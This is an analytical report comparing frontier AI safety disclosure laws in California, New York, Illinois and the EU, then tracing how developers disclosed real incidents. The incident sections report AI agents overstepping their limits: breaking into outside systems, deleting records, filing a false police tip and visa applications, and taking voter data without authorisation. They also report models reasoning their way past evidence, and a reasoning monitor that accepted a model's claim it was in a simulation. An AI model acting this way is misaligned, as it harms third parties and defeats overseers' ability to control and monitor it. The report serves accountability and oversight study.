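A large developer must publish a safety framework, which is its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each requires. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of any material change, it must publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders can compare versions and see whether a promise has weakened.

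The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks but largely lets them decide what the frameworks say. A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if its filter misses more than one in 10,000 weapons requests, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both release models whose filters miss one in 1,000, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Committing to a number also carries more legal risk than a vague promise in securities filings.

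SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report each time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that most of them already publish with a model. Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments and results, a developer can comply without publishing the test questions, the raw scores or its filter's miss rate.

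Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. No official has to approve a redaction before publication, but developers must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic had proposed a similar rule requiring companies to briefly identify and justify any omission from the public version.

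SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban extends beyond the reports that the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or a prospectus. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly but wrongly says its filter covers all traffic might therefore escape a penalty in California but still owe its shareholders damages under Section 11.

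The penalties are small for companies of this size. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a developer had misled the state might harm it more than the fine would.

### What only officials see

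Companies do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries may cover some of the most serious risks, such as flaws that models pass on to their successors, but the public cannot request them under the state's public records law.

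Reports of "critical safety incidents" have the same protection. Developers and members of the public file them through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
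- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth type of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. The first is surprisingly narrow, because SB 53 does not treat the theft of model weights as reportable until someone is hurt, even though the theft defeats most safeguards at once. A developer may choose to report it sooner.

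The public will learn about incidents mainly through an annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, so it could contain very little. If two developers filed three reports between them, the state could hardly describe any of the incidents without revealing which developer was involved.

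Employees may be a better source, because an employee who knows that a published claim is false may be the only person able to tell the Attorney General. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes protections for certain staff who tell the authorities that their employer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

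### The EU's duties

The AI Act covers more models than SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

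A code of practice published in July 2025 makes these general duties specific. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and include any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials should therefore be able to see test results that Californian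 officials receive only in summary form.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers under these rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

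### New York and Illinois

New York copied most of SB 53 and tightened parts of it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to other government bodies. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

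Under New York's law, a loss in the value of equity also does not count as property damage. If a developer's safety failure wiped $300 billion off its market value but injured nobody and destroyed nothing, it would not count as a catastrophe under the law. Securities law and safety law differ most here, since such a loss would plainly be material to shareholders.

Illinois goes beyond both states by requiring an outside check, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. California considered this first. An earlier version of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite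 the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement with Illinois identifying the company and its contacts, and whistleblower protections begin the same day. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The statute sets no later date for transparency reports on new models or for incident reports, so both apparently start in 2027.

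The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the audit terms. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

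A federal law may eventually replace the state laws. Illinois, New York and California all allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, though Illinois only if that standard includes audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes one candidate, a proposed bill that would require annual independent audits and incident reports to a federal under secretary.

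### Deadlines compared

| Regime | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
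| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that it occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| All three states | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state's emergency or financial services agency |
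| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer receives its audit report | 30 days | The public, emergency management agency and Attorney General, all with redactions |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
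| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material | SEC and the public |

When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A developer that took three weeks to work out that its model was involved in a power cut would still meet the EU deadline if it reported two days later. New York and Illinois leave less room for delay, because their 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

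### When a model breaks into someone else's system

Of the rules in the table, only the SEC's requires a prompt public report of an incident. The SEC did not write the rule with AI agents in mind, and it applies only to companies that file periodic reports, which now include Anthropic but not OpenAI. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident is material and, if so, describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effects. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

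Suppose a developer is testing an agent on its own servers and the agent breaks into a hospital chain's patient records. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event, on or conducted through a company's information systems, that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. On an ordinary reading, the developer does not have to file, because the break-in was conducted through its systems but endangered the hospital chain's. The hospital chain must file if it is a listed company and the incident is material to it.

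If the agent had first escaped its sealed test environment and could reach the developer's source code or customer data, it would have jeopardised the developer's own systems, so the incident would meet the definition. The developer would still have to judge whether the incident was material. Even if the rule does not apply, the developer may have to disclose the break-in elsewhere. For example, it may have to update its next risk factors if an earlier version described such a break-in as only hypothetical.

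State safety law might not require a report either. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would be a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code is the most likely to apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a developer's model and explicitly mentions cyberattacks. An American developer could therefore have to report a break-in at an American hospital within five days to officials in Brussels, but not to any American safety regulator.

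### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is roughly 100 pages long and covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. For each of four dangers, Anthropic describes how its models might contribute, what they can do, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It rates the risks of sabotage by its models and of help with known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk of new types of weapon as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

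The report gives regulators and investors much more detail about particular safeguards than the prospectus does. Anthropic says that it protects its more capable models with classifiers and pays outsiders to find weaknesses in them. It also says that it manually vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, searches for widely available ways to defeat the classifiers, and has controls against theft of the model weights. The report distinguishes the risk that Anthropic's models add to that from competitors' models from the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. A developer that considered only the added risk could call a dangerous release harmless on the grounds that a rival had already released something similar.

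Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as the company's main compliance document, and the Responsible Scaling Policy behind the risk reports as voluntary. The compliance framework includes cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which are not among the four categories in the February report, so a reader who wanted Anthropic's assessment of hacking risk would have to look elsewhere.

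The division also affects liability. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated the compliance framework as its own. If Anthropic broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the company had made a misleading statement, which is harder to prove because of the good-faith exemption.

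### OpenAI's documents on Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 edition applies this level to models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version it began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give more organisations less restricted access through its Daybreak programme.

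These documents connect a measured capability to a specific access restriction, unlike Anthropic's general warnings to investors about access. They also contain a claim against OpenAI's commercial interest, since customers might hesitate to buy a model that its maker calls critically dangerous, although some may take the label as proof of its capability. California's ban on misleading statements applies to what OpenAI wrote, but Section 11 does not, because OpenAI has no listed shares.

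Outsiders can check some of the two companies' statements and not others:

| Statement | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's classifiers guard Claude Opus 4.6 against weapons requests | Whether they block test requests from her own account, but not whether they run on every account |
| Anthropic manually vets users whom it exempts from the classifiers | Very little without the vetting records |
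| Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own | How the released model behaves in her tests, but not how it behaves inside Anthropic |
| The risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible | Whether the published reasoning supports the rating, which is a judgement |
| The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests | Whether it refuses hers |
| Only selected users have Astra's strongest cyber features | Whether OpenAI refuses her access, but not who else has it |
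| OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Nothing without internal records |

Outsiders can disprove a claim by testing more easily than they can confirm it. If Astra's public version fulfilled a single request for attack code, that would show it does not always refuse, but even after 1,000 refusals, a differently worded request might still succeed. Most of what SB 53 requires developers to tell officials in confidence concerns the company's internal conduct, which is even harder for outsiders to test.

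### Voluntary reports

Before these laws took effect, governments relied on voluntary disclosure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire based on a code of conduct from the G7. Every company answers the same questions, so readers can in principle compare the answers.

Anthropic (2025) filed a ten-page response in April 2025, and most of its answers refer the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, so the OECD's record of what Anthropic said depends on a web page that Anthropic can edit. When asked whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal model weights, Anthropic referred readers to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". By July 2026 the corresponding section was called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and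 none of its eight items mentioned insider threats. The change is not evidence that Anthropic ended such a programme, but someone who follows the 2025 answer today will not find out whether there was one.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to additional measures, including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the government cannot fine a signatory that does not appoint an auditor.

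A company can face legal consequences for how it describes a voluntary promise to others. If Anthropic told investors that an outside auditor had reviewed its safety controls when none had, shareholders could sue for securities fraud, and California might treat the statement as misleading. A company avoids most of that risk by saying only that it supports the accord.

### Confidential or public

Security is the strongest reason to keep some reports confidential, since a precise account of an attack could help others repeat it before the developer has fixed the flaw. The threat of lawsuits and a falling share price also discourages companies from reporting doubtful cases. Aviation authorities have long accepted confidential reports of near misses for a similar reason, because pilots are more willing to describe mistakes if the report will not end their careers. However, these schemes work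 partly because officials and researchers publish lessons from thousands of reports, whereas frontier developers may file only a handful each year.

Public reports help people who can act on them. A hospital could switch off a faulty agent, a rival developer could look for the same flaw in its own model, and an investor could compare the incident with the company's risk factors. Publication also makes it harder for an agency that lacks staff or expertise to ignore a report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build, through structured transparency, the evidence needed for future regulation. But outside researchers cannot help interpret that evidence if the most informative reports stay confidential.

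Much of this conflict is about timing and detail. A developer could tell officials everything within 72 hours, and the agency could publish the type of failure, the number of people affected and the fix once the danger had passed. None of the three state laws requires such a public account of an individual incident. All three let officials share reports with other government bodies, and none exempts a company from telling investors about something material just because it has told a safety agency in confidence.

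### What an audit could add

Disclosure itself, public or not, may not be enough. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raises this question about catastrophic risk and calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime. A compliance document is the developer's own account of what it did. Without access to test records and system logs, officials cannot tell whether the developer ran every test it describes, left out a bad result, or failed to notice an incident it should have reported. When Anthropic published the February risk report, its classifiers were not running on contractors' chats, and an outside reader could not have discovered this.

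An auditor under the Illinois law might have done so, depending on how she approached the job. She checks compliance with one section of the statute, which covers the framework, the reports and the ban on misleading statements but sets no minimum detection rate. If a framework requires monthly tests of a filter, she can confirm that the tests took place, and the developer can pass even if the filter performs badly, as long as the framework allows it and the public reports are not misleading. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in another section, so she may examine the developer's procedures for handling incidents without searching for any that it failed to report.

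Her findings also depend on which data she can access. Suppose that a classifier is switched off for 2% of conversations and she examines 200 chosen at random from all of them. She has only about a 2% chance of missing the gap (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). But if the gap affects only contractors' conversations and the developer gives her a list that omits them, she will not find it however many she examines. She therefore has to establish that the list is complete before she tests the classifier.

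## Incidents compared with what was disclosed

An auditor can check only the records a developer provides, but an incident may leave evidence with victims, police or rival companies. From September 2025, spies used a Claude model to attack other organisations, and AI agents broke into real computer systems they were not supposed to access. The dates in each case show how long developers took to notice, warn those affected, and tell the public and investors.

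| Incident | Happened | Developer learned | Those affected or an authority learned | Public learned | Investor document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-linked espionage with Claude | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Over the ten days after detection | 13 November 2025 | By 26 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's first three test breaches | From April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | From 27 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | By 26 October 2026 |
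| Anthropic's fourth test breach | January 2026 | August 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | By 26 October 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face knew by 16 July 2026 | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July 2026 | None public |
| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Not established | 10 September 2026 | Not established | None public |
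| Google's test breach | May 2026 | Not established | Not established | September 2026 | Not established |

Anthropic's confidential drafts may have covered its incidents before the public filing of 26 October.

The espionage campaign is the only case here in which outsiders deliberately misused a model. In Anthropic's account, quoted in SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025), the company responded over ten days by mapping the operation, banning accounts, working with the authorities and notifying affected organisations "as appropriate", which leaves unclear whether it warned every target. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after detecting it. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's S-1 describes an attempt on roughly 30 targets around the world, with a limited number of successful intrusions. This is close to the company's November 2025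 statement, which referred to a "small number" of successes.

When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company worked out four days later that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced this the next day. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role quickly once it knew, but it had taken at least a week to recognise it.

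The Medicare case is harder to judge because some dates are missing, including when OpenAI noticed the incident. OpenAI reported it to the government between 72 and 101 days after the agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If OpenAI noticed in June, it kept the incident from the government for more than two months. If it noticed on 9 September, it reported within a day, but its monitoring had missed the access for more than two months. Google confirmed its breach at least three months after it happened. Even if Alphabet, Google's parent, left the breach out of its quarterly reports, that would be weak evidence of concealment, since a minor breach may not be material to a company of Alphabet's size.

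### Anthropic's accounts of its test breaches

Several Anthropic documents describe breaches that happened during its tests, so readers can compare what it told different audiences. The first was *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic had been measuring its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left them with access. Three models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

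In that post, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It wrote that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also said that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as grounds for cautious optimism, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

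In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew part of this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original sessions and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation barely changed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the breaches partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

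The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July post, which was that the internal research model had stopped by itself. It continued the attack in most of its reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still calls the newer models' rates concerning and cautions that simulation results may not carry over to real systems.

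| | Post of 30 July | Assessment of September | S-1 of 26 October, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Three incidents in six test runs | Four incidents in seven test runs | Four models, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours |
| Explanation | Configuration error; models believed the targets were simulated | Configuration error, biased reasoning and recklessness | Configuration error in tests with an outside partner |
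| Harm described | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data; harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems | The same harmful software; bulk download of user data; deleted records | Administrator access, changed settings and access to one person's data |
| Reassurance | The newest model stopped by itself | No coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence | No evidence of coordination or of attempts to evade oversight |

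Anthropic wrote in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a database, but it did not mention the deleted records until its later account. Companies that publish within a week often lack the full facts, and Anthropic said it would update the July post if details changed. Still, the July post made the breaches look less serious than the later account did, both in the harm done and in the models' behaviour.

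### System cards and statutory reports

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 in June and found the breaches in late July, so the card could not have described them. Earlier cards contained milder examples of the same behaviour. Anthropic says that in one business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Readers could have learned of the tendency from those cards, but not how far it might go. Anthropic says its own pre-release checks did not warn it either. It has since promised a regular process for publishing, outside system cards, what it learns about its models' behaviour.

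The fourth breach shows the same limit in a risk report. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The next month, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low in a risk report that covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not discover the breach until August, so the people who wrote and reviewed the report lacked relevant evidence. The breach does not contradict the rating, because Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

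If Anthropic filed a statutory report on the breaches, the public cannot read it. This kind of document is designed for safety regulators, and it is the only one of the four that outsiders cannot compare with the rest. California may not have required a report, since nobody was hurt, the known damage was limited and Anthropic says the models never tried to hide what they had done. The EU's code of practice is more likely to have applied.

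### The version for investors

Anthropic disclosed the breaches on page 48 of its prospectus, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* ("Anthropic warned of the danger of its AI"). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises the one breach the company described in detail. An early version of a model pursued an impossible task, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and accessed someone's personal data. This appears to be the January case, which Anthropic had studied least and did not consider more severe than the other three. Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5.

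The press accounts of page 48 do not mention the harmful software that ran on 15 systems, the deleted records, the biased reasoning or the rates of 80% and 30%. Journalists may have omitted some of these details. If Anthropic omitted them, investors learned that human error had exposed some outside systems, but not that the models had ignored evidence that those systems were real. The difference affects how hard the problem is to fix, because a company can fix a network setting in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

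Anthropic did, however, describe the breaches as events that had already happened. It also reported past cases of models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", according to Bloomberg Law (a sandbox is a sealed-off test environment). Elsewhere, the filing described much the same conduct as a possibility. CBS News reports a warning that models could gain access to third-party systems, and someone who read only that passage would not know that four models had already done so. Anthropic was less direct about the lapse in its biological-weapons classifiers, which the reported warnings mention only as something that may happen.

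Anthropic had already published the breaches on its website, so it would have been risky to describe them to investors as only possibilities. Even so, a syndicated report that NDTV carried called the breaches "previously undisclosed", although Anthropic had announced three in July and the fourth in September. Investors can miss such announcements, so a prospectus can still inform them even when it adds little new information.

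Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to NDTV. It warned that such pauses could leave it behind competitors.

### Where the time went

Nearly all the delay in disclosing Anthropic's test breaches came before anyone noticed them. The earliest of the three incidents announced in July went undetected for between 85 and 114 days, and the January breach went undetected for at least six months. Anthropic started notifying the organisations three days after identifying the first three incidents, and told the public three days after that. One organisation had still not been contacted at the time of the public announcement, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

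Better monitoring could have saved months, whereas a legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have saved at most a few days. The test runs in the four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an alert could have reached a person while the models were still running. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

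In the espionage case, most of the known delay came after detection. Anthropic needed time to investigate, and a premature announcement might have alerted the attackers. But the investigation it described took ten days, and the public waited about two months. The people most at risk may have heard sooner, since Anthropic says it notified affected organisations during the investigation.

### Who noticed and who spoke first

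Anthropic detected the espionage campaign itself, among customers whose use it monitors. It found its test breaches only because OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted it to search its old test records, starting on 23 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed that a model had broken in. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the breaches might have stayed unknown for much longer.

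The models in these tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, because the aim was to measure what they could do unrestrained. The breaches therefore happened outside the monitoring that covers customers. The espionage campaign suggests that this monitoring can catch a serious attack, but neither case can be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other attacks by customers Anthropic missed.

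On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested Mythos 5 as an outsider, reported another case, in which the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after researchers deliberately gave it access and switched off its cyber safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no escape from the test environment and no real-world harm. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and plans to study it separately, so its figure of four does not cover every known incident in tests of its models.

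Anthropic later checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three breaches it announced in July. Its new monitors that can block a model in real time reliably caught the behaviour, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three attacks. But a different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, the one Anthropic considered most worrying. The model had argued that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that argument. The successes are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic already knew what kind of attack it was testing for.

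### Smaller incidents disclosed in October 2026

After the summer, Anthropic widened its search from break-ins to any case where a model had used real websites in ways the company did not intend. On 9 October it disclosed a group of less serious incidents, several involving government websites.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic learned | Those affected learned | Public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
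| False tip about a murder in Philadelphia | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Twenty US visa applications | 19 in August of a disputed year, one in May 2026 | Not established | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Voter counts from the state of Georgia | Not established | Not established | Weeks before 25 October 2026 | 9 October 2026, without the state's name; Georgia named on 25 October |

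The Philadelphia case has the fullest record. During a test, a Claude model came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that the site's spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and nine more to tell the police. The police then publicly criticised the company a few hours before it published its own account, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* ("Anthropic's AI model oversteps its limits"), a Vietnamese article based on the *Washington Post*.

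Sources disagree about when most of the visa applications reached the State Department. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025, while 24h says only "August", which a reader in October 2026 would take to mean August 2026. If PJ Media's date is right, the activity went undetected for a year longer. The department said it had not processed any of the applications and that nobody had breached its systems.

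Anthropic said that a model working on an internal statistics project had obtained Georgia voter counts without paying the usual fee and without a person asking it to. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* reports that state officials confirmed this. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that the secretary of state's office said the information was free. If the office is right, Anthropic described its model's conduct as worse than it was.

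The affected party can also delay publication. Anthropic told Georgia and the White House about the incident weeks before Curi and Isenstadt (2026) named the state on 25 October in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. White House officials had urged Georgia to disclose it sooner, according to an unnamed person whose account IBTimes UK relays. Anthropic had chosen not to name the governments concerned, on the grounds that naming them might expose weaknesses in their websites.

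These cases did little damage, but they are useful evidence because they came from a search for minor misbehaviour as well as disasters. They also led the White House to demand immediate notice of such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 9 October 2026). PJ Media reported that the officials' statement set no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

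### Incidents that remain unknown

A list of disclosed incidents cannot show how many occurred. Each one is public because someone noticed it, traced it to a model and reported it, or it leaked. Suppose one developer has ten serious incidents, finds eight and publishes them all. Another has 40, finds four and publishes two. From public reports, the first would look four times as dangerous as the second, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

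The number of breaches Anthropic found depended on how thoroughly it searched. It had found none of this kind before 23 July. Its review of 141,006 test runs then found three, but missed a set of records that also turned out to have had internet access, including the record of a fourth breach. Anthropic next scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four breaches and no others as severe.

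The search found all four breaches again, which is mildly reassuring. A search that detects only half of such breaches would have about a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). At an 80% detection rate, the chance would be about 41%, so the result is quite compatible with a search that misses one breach in five. These estimates also assume that the four are a fair test, which they may not be, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

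Measured delays are distorted in a similar way, because nobody can measure the delay of an incident that is still secret. Suppose a company has two incidents a month, one of which always becomes public after a month and the other after two years. After the first year, the public would know of about a dozen incidents, all with a delay of one month, but the true average delay would be more than twelve months. The delays in the tables above therefore probably understate how long such incidents usually stay secret.

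Companies also have more reason to publish some incidents than others. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that the espionage report advertised Claude's power and Anthropic's vigilance, and that earlier disclosures had improved the company's reputation. She also cited research suggesting that scandals generally hurt companies and that repeated or vague disclosures can make customers sceptical. A developer looks better when it reports foiling foreign spies than when it reports leaving a filter switched off, so the tables may underrepresent attacks that developers should have caught but didn't.

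The mix of incidents is also unrepresentative because models are unusually likely to break into something during hacking tests. These tests reward a model for persistence and for finding ways round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times, as Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. They also leave detailed records that a developer can search years later, whereas a customer's agent may do its damage on the customer's own system. A large number of test breaches is therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

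A company that discloses incidents may still not say how many it found. Anthropic did not give the number of incidents found in its October review, according to 24h. The outlet also quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale Collective as saying that the disclosures were still insufficient. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons, NDTV reports. Without a number or dates, outsiders cannot tell whether such attempts are becoming more common.

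An investigator with access to the underlying records could narrow this uncertainty. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the four test breaches for an initial eight weeks. METR may read records from outside the period of the breaches and question employees, whom Anthropic has permitted to share confidential information. It could therefore look for incidents at Anthropic that the company's own searches missed, but not for incidents at other developers.

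## How regulators and courts use the disclosures

METR can read Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic agreed to let it. Government agencies and courts can often compel a company to hand over such records, and can penalise it if its public statements are false. SEC staff usually act first, by questioning a prospectus before the shares go on sale.

### What SEC staff asked SpaceX

The SEC released its correspondence with SpaceX on 13 July 2026, a month after the company listed. If Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November, the SEC cannot release its correspondence with Anthropic before about 17 December.

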